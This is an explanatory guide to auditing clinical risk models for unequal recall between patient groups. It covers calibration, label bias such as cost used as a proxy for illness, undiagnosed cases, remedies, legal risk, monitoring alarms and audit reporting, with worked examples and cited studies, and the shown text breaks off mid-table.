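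Weighting by the inputs has a similar weakness. Suppose a model predicts badly for people over 85 because its training data included few of them, and rural areas have more people of that age. Weighting will make the rural gap look like an effect of age, even though a better model could have closed it. Pfohl and colleagues warn about this problem with their method. The method is also of little use when the inputs nearly identify a person's group, because the other group then has hardly any comparable people.

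### An explained gap is still a gap

Thoma and colleagues concluded that the differences they found in SPARRA were not a fault of the score. Even if they are right, knowing that the score was calibrated does not benefit someone who needed help and did not get it.

Chouldechova works out this point for criminal sentencing. Suppose a court gives a long sentence to everyone with a high score and a short one to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups is the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short sentences. Precision does not enter the formula. The same algebra applies when a high score brings help instead of punishment. Among people who will have the event, the difference in the chance of being offered help is the difference in recall, which for C and D is 37 points, whatever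 its cause. Kleinberg and colleagues consider calibration essential but think it may still be important to know when a calibrated score treats the true cases of two groups differently.

Calibration can also hide a cause that someone could fix, because a score is correct only for the information the model has. Group D's 1,900 people at 5% risk might consist of 100 people at 50%, whose records are nearly empty, and 1,800 at 2.5%. Together they would still have 95 cases, so a model that could not tell them apart would be perfectly calibrated if it scored them all at 5%. With complete records, the model would flag 200 people in D and find 100 of the 145 cases, a recall of 69%, with precision still at 50%. The original gap would then be due almost entirely to poor records, and neither a calibration plot nor weighting by the score would show it.

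An auditor who finds unequal recall in a calibrated model should check how complete each group's records are. If they are equally complete, the gap may well exist because the event is harder to predict in some groups than in others. If one group has half as many visits and test results on file, better records might raise its recall without taking help away from other groups.

### When the disadvantaged group has the better number

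Unequal care can make a model look better for the group that receives worse care. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, investigated a model that predicts which patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. Some of them had developed the model at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.97) and 0.86 for white patients (0.85 to 0.88). The higher AUC for Black patients surprised them, because only 1,175 of the 24,040 patients in the data were Black, and earlier research had found that Black patients have worse access to pain treatment.

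They refitted a second published model, for patients who had not recently taken opioids, and found a difference in the same direction. The AUC was 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for white patients, but the sample was smaller and this gap could have been due to chance (p = 0.075).

The Black patients varied more in predicted risk, in other illnesses and in how disadvantaged their neighbourhoods were. More variation raises the AUC because a very sick person is easy to rank above a very healthy one. When nearly everyone in a group has a similar risk, it is hard to predict who will have the event, even with a good model. Groups C and D differ in the same way, and their AUCs are 0.80 and 0.66 even though their scores are equally accurate.

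To test this explanation, Ladhania and colleagues matched each Black patient with the one or two most similar white patients. They matched on sex and the variables used by either model, but not on the outcome. The first model's AUC for white patients rose to 0.88 with one match per Black patient and 0.89 with two. The distribution of predicted risk among the matched white patients also became more similar to that of the Black patients.

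| White patients compared | AUC, white | AUC, Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| One match per Black patient | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Two matches per Black patient | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

Matching removed between a quarter and a half of the gap. Ladhania and colleagues emphasize that the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant, but matching also discarded most of the white patients, which makes any difference harder to detect. Patient characteristics probably explain part of the gap, but it is unclear how much.

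Recall, precision and three other measures were also better for Black patients before matching, and became more similar afterwards. Specificity was the exception, as the classifier wrongly flagged a larger share of Black patients without persistent opioid use. This may be because persistent use was more common among Black patients (26%, versus 20% of white patients) and their scores were higher.

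Ladhania and colleagues think unequal care may explain the differences between patients, but they say their results are consistent with this and do not prove it. They also could not rule out errors in the outcome measure. The model predicts filled prescriptions, and a patient whose doctor refuses to prescribe opioids fills none, whatever that patient's pain or dependence. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a high AUC in a minority group does not prove the group is well served. Ladhania and colleagues observe that it would be better to belong to a group with uniformly low risk and a low AUC than to one with varied risk and a high AUC.

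They recommend a matched analysis whenever an audit compares AUCs. If matching leaves the gap unchanged, the cause probably lies outside the matched variables. It could be unrecorded income, insurance or access to care, or errors in the outcome. In a study of acute kidney injury that they cite, matching did not reduce the gap between women and men.

### Test data that leave people out

The people in a test set may differ from the people the model will score. Suppose the test data contain everyone in group D at 50% risk but only half of those at 5%, because healthier people rarely visit the hospital that supplied the records. The data then include 50 cases among the high-risk people and about 48 among the low-risk people, so measured recall is 51% instead of 34%. The model remains perfectly calibrated, so a calibration plot would not reveal the problem. An auditor who knows how many low-risk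 people were left out can correct the recall by counting each remaining one twice.

The data are much harder to correct if a person's outcome affects whether they are included. For example, a clinic might call flagged patients back for an examination but learn about other patients only if they happen to return. Suppose the model flags 40 of 100 true cases, and all 40 enter the data. If only 30 of the 60 missed cases return, measured recall is 40 out of 70, or 57%, when true recall is 40%. If rural patients return less often than urban ones, the error will be larger for them.

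Pfohl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about calibration. If inclusion depends only on the recorded risk factors, or only on group membership, the best possible model that uses group membership remains calibrated in the full population, but it may not if inclusion depends on the outcome. If inclusion depends on both the outcome and the group, the same score can mean different risks in different groups. The auditor cannot detect this from the test data alone and needs outside information, such as a death registry or insurance claims that cover people who went elsewhere for care.

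### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of label bias is the commercial score for choosing patients for extra care, which Modenesi and colleagues re-examined with synthetic data. The original study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), used the real records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The rest of the top 45% were referred to their doctors, who considered them for the programme.

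The score predicted medical costs about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An audit that used cost as the outcome would have found little wrong.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. This gap arose because less money was spent on Black patients' care: $1,801 less per year than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distance, distrust and discrimination could all contribute. Although the cost records were accurate, cost was a biased measure of the need for care.

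A simulation estimated the effect on the programme by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same records, changing only the outcome.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
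|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, so overall accuracy would have given little reason to prefer one. Yet the proportion of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the last model as with the first.

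The company that made the score repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They did not need to add race to the model or change how it learned.

Modenesi and colleagues point out that auditors cannot detect bias in a recorded outcome by comparing predictions with that outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues found such a bias only because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results.

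### How undiagnosed cases raise measured recall

Undiagnosed illness can completely hide a recall gap. Suppose 100 urban and 100 rural people have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed all the urban patients but only 60 of the rural ones. The other 40 rarely see a doctor, so their records are sparse and their risk scores are low.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
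| Diagnosed | 100 | 60 |
| Diagnosed and flagged | 75 | 45 |
| Undiagnosed and flagged | 0 | 8 |
| Measured recall | 75% | 75% |
| True recall | 75% | 53% |

The audit reports equal recall because it counts only the 60 diagnosed rural patients, of whom the model flagged 45. The model actually flagged 53 of the 100 rural people who have the condition. The audit does not count the 32 people whom both the doctors and the model missed as missed cases. The 8 undiagnosed people whom the model flagged count as false positives, which makes rural precision look worse than it is.

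Measured recall is too high whenever the model flags people with an undiagnosed condition less often than people with a diagnosed one. This is likely if a lack of care leaves people with neither a diagnosis nor the earlier records that would raise their scores. If the model flagged both groups equally often, measured recall would be right. Chouldechova describes a similar problem with reoffending scores. In the figures she cites, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably had. If police catch offenders of one race more often, the error rates by race will be misleading.

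*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect" and measures it by deliberately corrupting one group's labels in sets of images. In one set, as the corruption increased from 50% to 75%, the measured performance gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

Training on wrong labels can also damage the model itself. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) relabelled some of a disadvantaged group's true cases as non-cases before training. This reduced the group's recall and affected fairness considerably more than including fewer people from the group did. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) relabelled 25% of one group's cases in a similar experiment with medical images. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the images gave few clues to group membership,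 because the model could learn the right pattern from the other group. The loss of accuracy grew as the groups became easier to tell apart.

The best check is a measurement that everyone receives, because it does not depend on how often they see a doctor. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares recorded diagnoses with laboratory tests taken when people joined a study. Many people whose results were in the range for disease had no recorded diagnosis, and for kidney function and anaemia the missing diagnoses were added only slowly. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found about a quarter fewer of the unrecorded cases than models trained on the tests. However, a single test cannot prove that a disease is chronic.

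Without such a measurement, the auditor can still work out how much undiagnosed illness would change the result:

true recall = share diagnosed × recall among the diagnosed + share undiagnosed × recall among the undiagnosed

For the rural patients, diagnosed people contribute 0.6 × 75%, or 45 percentage points, to true recall. True recall is therefore between 45%, if the model flags none of the undiagnosed people, and 85%, if it flags all of them. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for several kinds of bias and warns that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security. Assuming that the model flags undiagnosed and diagnosed people equally often would make rural recall 75% and remove the gap, but that assumption is least plausible where care is hardest to get.

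## What to do about a gap, and how to watch it after deployment

A remedy works only if it fits the cause of the gap. More rural training data will not help if the recorded outcome is wrong, and a new threshold will not fill in missing medical records.

| Cause of the gap | Remedy that fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are too low for one group | Recalibrate that group's scores | Needs enough cases and uses group membership |
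| Scores are right, but fewer of the group's cases have high scores | A lower threshold for that group | More wrong flags per case found |
| The threshold misses too many cases in every group | A lower threshold for all | Needs many more places |
| Thin records or too few people in the training data | Better records, or more data from that group | Slow, and data from elsewhere may not help |
| The recorded outcome is biased | A different outcome | Needs a better measure of what matters |
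| Poor ranking that nobody can improve | Stop using the model for that group | The alternative may be worse |

A test for the cause of a gap can wrongly report that there is no gap if it examines the wrong inputs. Roy and colleagues built a test to distinguish model errors caused by misleading inputs from errors in the outcome records. It was right in all 144 simulated cases when they specified the relevant inputs and at most one cause was present. When they specified unrelated inputs, it failed to identify misleading inputs as the cause in any of 48 runs. It reported no material disparity in 36 of those runs and attributed the disparity to the outcome records in the other 12.

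### Recalibrating one group

A common way to recalibrate is Platt scaling, which adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

Each group gets its own α, which stretches the scores, and β, which shifts them. In the urban and rural example, rural scores are 0.47 too low and each point of score adds 1.5 to the log-odds. The right correction is therefore α = 1 and β = 0.7, which doubles the rural odds.

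| Rural patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 40% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 10% |
| True cases flagged | 80 | 117 |
| Wrong flags | 72 | 180 |

The service finds 37 more cases but also makes 108 more wrong flags, about three for each extra case. Its 20% threshold implies that it would accept up to four wrong flags per case, so the correction is worthwhile.

This assumes room for another 145 people. If the service can still help only 1,340, it has to raise the threshold for everyone, and recall becomes 56% in both groups. It then finds 31 more rural cases and 24 fewer urban ones. The total rises slightly because the places go to people with a higher true risk.

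Lowering the threshold for everyone without recalibrating would be a poor way to close this gap. A threshold of 11% would also raise rural recall to 59%, but it would raise urban recall to 75%, leaving a gap of about 17 points, and the service would have to help 2,400 people.

Recalibration is unreliable for small groups. With 200 rural cases, the estimate of β has a margin of error of about 0.17. With 20 cases, the margin is about 0.5, and rural recall after recalibration could be anywhere from roughly 45% to 71%.

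Recalibrating by race and by sex separately can still leave errors in groups defined by both. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) applied multicalibration to 160,016 emergency department visits in Boston. This method repeatedly corrects predictions for any group and score range in which the average prediction differs from the observed rate by more than one percentage point. Average calibration error in the combined groups fell from 0.083 to 0.074 when they applied the method to race and gender separately, and to 0.065 when they applied it to combinations of the two.

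### Group thresholds in KAISEN

Better calibration does not guarantee more equal error rates. Roy and colleagues tested this on KAISEN's synthetic patients, grouped by type of health insurance. They recalibrated each group's scores, then searched for the group thresholds that minimized the equalized-odds gap (the larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate) while keeping overall accuracy at or above 96% of its original level. They chose the thresholds on one set of patients and tested them on another, once for each of the 48 simulated cohorts.

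| | Average equalized-odds gap | Runs with a smaller gap | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.51 | – | 0.064 |
| Recalibrated by group | 0.52 | 19 of 48 | 0.058 |
| Recalibrated, with group thresholds | 0.22 | 48 of 48 | 0.058 |

Recalibration improved calibration in 33 runs but widened the equalized-odds gap in 28. It raises a group's recall if its scores were too low and lowers it if they were too high, whether or not that brings the group closer to the others. Rural patients had scores that were too low and the same base rate as urban patients, so correcting the scores closed the gap. In KAISEN, the event was 1.5 to 2.5 times as common in the most disadvantaged groups as in the least disadvantaged, so even perfect calibration would leave unequal error rates. The threshold search instead minimizes the gap directly.

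At a fixed threshold, Platt scaling makes a group's recall and false positive rate both rise or both fall, because it keeps the order of the scores. This contradicts Roy and colleagues' further suggestion that recalibration can move the two rates in opposite directions. Recalibration widens the gap between groups when it moves one group's rates away from another's.

All 48 successes come from one simulator and one attribute. We also can't tell from them how many gaps shrank because the classifier found more cases in the worse-served group, and how many because it found fewer in the better-served one.

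### Changing how the model learns

Developers can instead reweight the training data so that some people's records influence the model more. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) tested this and three other interventions on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital's database, and the test set had 4,400 stays and 494 deaths.

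After reweighting, the model's median recall in the ethnic groups was about 15% to 45%, compared with 70% to 96% for the original model and the other interventions. Its false positive rate was close to zero, and its accuracy and AUC looked favourable, so anyone who compared the models on those three measures could have chosen the one that missed most of the deaths.

Much of that loss may come from the threshold of 0.5. About 11% of the patients died. If scores follow bell curves, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.86 would flag only 28% of the patients who died at that threshold. The original model wrongly flagged 23% to 31% of survivors, depending on their insurance, which suggests that its scores were far too high. Reweighting may have lowered the scores without harming the ranking. If so, a lower threshold would recover much of the recall. Comparing the models at the same number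 of flags would show whether this is the case.

Al Noman and colleagues kept most of the neural network fixed and retrained its final layers on equal numbers of patients from each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The false positive rate fell from 31% to 23% for Medicare patients and from 23% to 18% for the other two insurance groups, while recall stayed at around 80% or higher.

Across the 30 combinations, this model's recall ranged from 33% to 100%, but half the combinations had five deaths or fewer. The model predicted 33 of 41 deaths among Black patients, including 17 of 18 among Black women with Medicare and 2 of 5 among those in the "other insurance" category. Four large groups of white patients had recalls of 68% to 78%, a spread that chance could easily produce. The false positive rates are better evidence of differences because far more patients survived than died.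 Among women of "other" ethnicity, the rate was 37% with Medicare and 21% with other insurance.

Training methods designed to help poorly served groups have rarely beaten ordinary training. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested several on five hospital prediction tasks. They trained separate models for each group, balanced the groups during training, and used methods that focus on the worst-served group. With few exceptions, no method did better for every group than a standard model trained on all patients. They concluded that further improvement may require more data or more informative measurements.

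A method can also narrow the gap on one measure and widen it on another. The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope described a pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.88 for men and 0.84 for women. Training on equal numbers of men and women, along with a technique to reduce the model's reliance on sex, narrowed the performance gap. But recall improved more for men, so the recall gap widened.

Published success rates therefore warrant caution. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Of these, 85% reported that their method reduced bias, but none had tested it in real clinical use.

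### More data, a different outcome, or no model

When a group's records are incomplete, the natural remedy is to improve them. In the asthma study where 41% of poorer children lacked relevant records, the model's balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*.

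Data from other hospitals are easier to get but less dependable. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained intensive-care models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another, and repeated this with 12 American hospitals. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others made the model more accurate for Black and white patients but less accurate for patients of "other" race. Neither a larger share of patients from a group nor a closer match between hospitals reliably predicted an improvement for that group.

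| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best added hospital | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Worst added hospital | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst added hospital, with recalibration | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues write that recalibration improved the worst results, but their figures show this only for white patients. Some of the variation must be chance, because only about 5% of patients at the hospital just described were of "other" race, or around 20 people in a test set of 400. The study also measured accuracy, not recall, and a model can gain accuracy by flagging fewer people even while it misses more cases.

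If the outcome a model predicts is biased, developers need to choose a different one, as the makers of the commercial care score did when they replaced cost with an index that included health. Comparing alternatives doesn't always take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as outcomes for that score, using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the patients available.

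If no remedy works, an organisation can stop using the model for the affected group. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends deciding in advance how large a disparity is acceptable, and restricting or suspending a system whose harm exceeds that limit. The decision should depend on what would replace the model. With 500 places, the uncorrected urban and rural model finds 18% of rural cases, while a lottery would find 5%. Switching it off for rural patients would harm them unless doctors could find more cases without it.

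### The case against equalizing

A service can equalize recall by serving the better-served group worse. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* gives examples from 366,825 episodes of opioid addiction treatment. All four models that predicted which patients would leave treatment early wrongly flagged Black patients 25 to 30 percentage points more often than white patients. Setting a separate threshold for each group cut this gap to about three points or less in three models but left it at 20 points in the fourth. White patients' false positive rate rose while Black patients' fell, and in some cases both groups ended up with more wrong flags.

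Developers can avoid this by trying to improve results for the worst-served group instead of making results equal across groups. Lett and colleagues trained a second set of models to reduce the highest missed-case rate in any combined group while keeping overall performance high. The average missed-case rate across the groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5%, and the AUC stayed at 0.85. Since the ranking was no better overall, some of the gain may have come from flagging more people. At a children's hospital the rate fell less, from 10.8% to 10.2%, and average precision across thresholds fell slightly.

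Another objection is that equalizing error rates can reduce net benefit. In 2022, Pfohl and colleagues studied the net benefit of using models of heart disease and stroke risk to decide who should take statins. Adding fairness goals to training typically gave no group more net benefit than a calibrated model with a suitable threshold.

This objection applies to the version of the urban and rural example where the rural base rate is 5.2%, because the scores there are already right. Lowering the rural threshold from 20% to 11% would still raise recall from 40% to 59%, but it would find only 19 more cases and add 114 wrong flags. That is six wrong flags for each extra case, more than the four the service accepts.

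However, accepting four wrong flags per case assumes that help does equal good everywhere. If it did twice as much good for rural patients, because they live an hour from the nearest emergency department, the service should accept eight. The right rural threshold would then be 1/(1 + 8), or 11%, which is also the threshold that equalizes recall. Pfohl and colleagues' result also doesn't rule out a correction for undiagnosed illness, because they assume there is none.

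### The legal risk

Using race or sex to set thresholds can break the law even when the aim is to help. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in American law, means treating people differently because of their group, as separate thresholds for Black and white patients do. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a group, so a common threshold that misses far more Black patients could raise a claim of this kind.

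American courts apply their strictest test when a public body classifies people by race, and a somewhat less strict test when it classifies them by sex. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination on these grounds in health care. European Union law allows only narrow exceptions for direct racial discrimination, but it permits a neutral rule with unequal effects if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Recalibrating scores by group raises the same legal problem as setting thresholds by group, because a patient's race or sex changes the score.

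Some remedies, such as changing the outcome the model predicts, do not require giving the model patients' race. Developers can also add the cause of the error as an input, such as the number of past visits on record, so that the model does not treat an empty record as a sign of good health. This would also help urban patients with sparse records. Rural residence and low income generally have less legal protection than race and sex, so correcting for rurality carries less legal risk, although it may still affect racial groups unequally.

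### What to monitor

A remedy that works at launch can stop working when a hospital changes its record system, a clinic closes or the population ages. Recall for a one-year prediction takes a year to measure, so a service also needs earlier warning signs.

| Measure for each group | When it is known | What a change may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs, average score and share flagged | The same day | New recording habits, or a real change in health |
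| Share of flagged people who get help | Within weeks | Staff shortages, or staff overriding the score |
| Predicted compared with observed events | After the prediction period | Scores that are now too high or too low |
| Recall and false positive rate | After the prediction period | A change in who gets missed or wrongly flagged |

If the rural correction stopped working, the share of rural patients flagged would fall from 15% to 8% at the next scoring. With 2,000 patients, chance would almost never cause such a drop. The service could then check whether the patients or the records had changed.

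### How a cumulative-sum alarm works

A small group's recall jumps around so much that a single bad quarter means little. A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up the bad results over time:

new total = max(0, old total + (current gap − normal gap) − allowance)

The allowance absorbs small fluctuations, and the total never goes below zero, so good periods do not build up credit against later bad ones. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a set limit. Suppose the normal gap between urban and rural recall is zero, the allowance is 5 points and the limit is 20:

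| Quarter | Recall gap (points) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 13 | 24 (alarm) |

With about 50 rural cases a quarter, the margin of error for the gap is 15 points, so the gap would not be significant in any of these quarters alone. A lower limit would raise the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. Monthly results would not remove the problem, because each would cover only about 17 rural cases.

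Roy and colleagues tested such an alarm on the gap between privately insured patients and those with Medicaid or no insurance. The alarm's limit was a multiple of the gap's normal standard deviation. They calculated the gap for successive batches of 1,200 patients and lowered the disadvantaged group's scores from the twentieth batch onward.

| Limit (standard deviations) | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average batches between false alarms |
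|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 batches | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 batches | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 batches | 11 | 52 |

At the middle limit, about 3,000 patients on average received faulty scores before the alarm went off. This average excludes the eight changes the alarm never detected.

The simulation used three random seeds, each producing one cohort per disease. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one seed and seven of the eight missed changes from another. The seed with most of the misses had the noisiest gap before the change, which raised its limit and made the alarm less sensitive. Each hospital therefore needs to set its own limit rather than copy another's, using data from a period when the model was working normally, after deciding how often it can investigate a false alarm.

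### When prevention makes the model look worse

Successful help lowers measured recall, because people whose admission it prevents no longer count as true cases. If the model would find a share *r* of cases without any help, and help prevents a share *e* of those it finds, then

measured recall = *r*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *r* × *e*)

After the rural correction, *r* is 59% in both groups. Suppose again that help prevents half of the admissions among flagged urban patients but only a quarter among flagged rural ones.

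| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Would be admitted without help | 800 | 200 |
| Flagged | 469 | 117 |
| Flagged, admission prevented | 235 | 29 |
| Flagged, still admitted | 234 | 88 |
| Not flagged, admitted | 331 | 83 |
| Measured recall | 41% | 51% |

The model works as well as before, and rural patients benefit less from the programme than urban patients do. But an alarm based on recall would suggest that the model had deteriorated, especially for urban patients. Precision also falls, and predicted admissions exceed observed ones. Recalibrating to these outcomes would lower the scores of the people who benefit most, who could then lose the help that keeps them out of hospital.

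A service can get a clean baseline by running the model silently before launch, scoring real patients without showing staff the results. Gadhoumi and colleagues describe this as a standard stage in Duke Health's oversight of clinical algorithms. After launch, the service should record who received help and when. If it has too few places for everyone at similar risk, it can allocate some by lottery and compare admissions between those who got a place and those who did not, separately for urban and rural patients.

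## What the audit report should contain, and what rules require

The people who decide what to do about a recall gap, such as a medical director or a hospital committee, usually don't see the patient data. They depend on the auditor's report, so it must contain enough information for them to judge how many people the model misses in each group and how sure the auditor is.

### The report table

The main table needs a column for each group and one for the difference between them. The table below shows the urban and rural example at the threshold of 20% predicted risk, with 95% intervals in brackets.

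| | Urban | Rural | Urban minus rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8,000 | 2,000 | |
| Events (emergency admissions) | 800 | 200 | |
| Base rate | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Flagged | 1,189 (15%) | 152 (8%) | 7 points (6 to 9) |
| Missed cases | 331 | 120 | |
| Recall | 59% (55 to 62) | 40% (33 to 47) | 19 points (11 to 26) |
| False positive rate | 10% (9 to 11) | 4% (3 to 5) | 6 points (5 to 7) |
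| Precision | 39% (37 to 42) | 53% (45 to 60) | −13 points (−22 to −5) |
| F1 | 0.47 (0.44 to 0.50) | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.52) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| AUC | 0.86 (0.84 to 0.87) | 0.86 (0.83 to 0.88) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Brier score | 0.068 (0.064 to 0.072) | 0.072 (0.062 to 0.081) | −0.004 (−0.014 to 0.007) |
| Observed / predicted events | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) | 1.65 (1.45 to 1.89) | −0.65 (−0.88 to −0.43) |

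The last row summarizes calibration. A value of 1.65 means that 65% more rural patients went into hospital than the model predicted. A single ratio can hide errors that cancel out, such as scores that are too high for healthy people and too low for sick ones. The report therefore also needs a calibration plot for each group.

The rows for recall and calibration clearly show a problem. A reader who saw only the rows for F1, the AUC and the Brier score would find no sign of it, because the interval for the difference includes zero in all three.

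Counts matter as much as percentages. The model missed more urban patients than rural ones, 331 against 120, but only because there were four times as many urban cases. The gap in recall accounts for roughly 37 of the 120 rural misses. A committee can weigh the cost of a remedy more easily against 37 missed emergencies a year than against a gap of 19 percentage points.

With more than two or three groups, it is easier to give each group its own row in the table. The auditor then has to say what each group is compared with. Comparing each racial group with the largest one gives different gaps from comparing it with everyone else, and readers can't tell from the numbers alone which method the auditor used.

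### What belongs beside the table

The same figures can support different decisions depending on how the auditor chose the threshold and the groups. The entries below and the patients are invented.

| Information | Entry for the urban and rural example |
|---|---|
| Threshold and reason | 20% predicted risk, because the service will make four unneeded offers of help to reach one patient who needs it |
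| Group definitions | Rural means a home in a census tract with RUCA code 10, 2020 edition; all other tracts count as urban |
| Missing data | Another 60 patients had no usable address; 9 were admitted, and the model flagged 3 of them |
| Planned comparison | Urban and rural recall at the 20% threshold |
| Unplanned comparison | Recall by age among rural patients, added after the gap appeared and not yet checked in new data |
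| Gap judged to matter | 5 points of recall, recorded before anyone saw the results |
| Likely cause | Rural scores are too low, since base rates and AUCs match but admissions exceed predictions; sparse records may be the reason, but nobody has tested this |
| Decision | The medical director decides by 1 March whether to recalibrate rural scores, and the team repeats the audit after a year |

The entry on causes should separate findings from the auditor's suspicions. In this example, the calibration figures are good evidence that rural scores are too low, but they give no evidence of the cause. If the auditor blamed sparse records without testing that explanation, the service might spend a year improving its records and find the gap unchanged.

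Auditors are most likely to leave out the last entry, because it isn't a statistical result. An auditor can calculate that recalibration would require 145 more places, but someone who controls the budget has to decide whether to pay for them. If the report doesn't give a name and a date, it can circulate for months while the model continues to miss the same patients.

The main finding belongs in the first paragraph of the report, because a busy reader may read no further. Here the finding is that, at the threshold in use, the model flagged 40% of the rural patients who were later admitted and 59% of the urban ones. That gap of 19 points (11 to 26) is well above the 5 points the service had said it would accept.

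### The same results in a weak report

A developer could describe the results for these 10,000 patients very differently. The developer might write that the model predicted emergency admission with an AUC of 0.85, and that it performs equally well in urban and rural areas because its AUC was 0.86 in both.

Both figures are correct, but the conclusion is wrong. Readers can't detect the mistake from the summary because recall depends on a threshold, which the summary leaves out. Adding confidence intervals would make the summary look more rigorous but not more informative.

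A reader who receives such a summary can ask for the threshold, the number of true cases in each group, and how many of those cases the model flagged. These figures are enough to calculate each group's recall and its confidence interval. A developer who has computed an AUC for each group already has the scores and outcomes needed to supply them.

### How common subgroup reporting is

Most published studies give no results by group. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2015 and 2026. Many of the models predict who is likely to die soon, so that doctors can offer timely palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering.

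| Whether the study addressed equity | Studies |
|---|---|
| Fully | 8 (7%) |
| Partially | 8 (7%) |
| Not at all | 105 (87%) |

Even the label "fully" is generous, because a study needed only to report performance for demographic groups, use a method to reduce bias, or report a formal measure of equity. A study that reported one AUC for men and another for women would have qualified. Fewer than eight studies may therefore have reported recall by group.

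Some of the 121 studies had no classifier to audit because they clustered patients or analysed the text of conversations. But 84 used supervised classification, the usual way to build a risk score. Even if all eight studies rated "fully" were among those 84, they would make up less than 10% of that group.

Some of the studies without subgroup results had moved beyond early experiments, which makes the omission more worrying. Zaidi and colleagues found that 21 of the 121 studies had reached clinical use or a test in real care. Only 16 studies addressed equity even partially, so at least five of those 21 did not address it at all, and the true number is probably higher.

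Researchers who do compare groups often leave out the uncertainty. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of the fairness of hiring software and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. They propose a standard "AI Risk Report Card" that would show the severity of a possible harm and the uncertainty about it. Nobody has yet tested whether readers make better decisions with the card.

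### How much work an audit takes

In 2021 and 2022, a team at Stanford's hospital system tracked the hours it spent auditing two models that predict death within about a year. Doctors use such predictions to decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for end-of-life care. One model came from Epic, which makes the hospital's record software, and Stanford developed the other. The audit took 115 person-hours, or about three weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over eight to ten months.

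The team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one year, or two years in primary care, and counted a "no" as a case. This was quicker than waiting to see which patients died, but it weakened the audit's results. In earlier research, doctors anticipated anywhere from 12% to 93% of actual deaths this way. Doctors could also see the Stanford model's flags while they answered, which may have made that model look better than it was.

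| Patients in general hospital medicine | Epic model | Stanford model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 45% | 25% |
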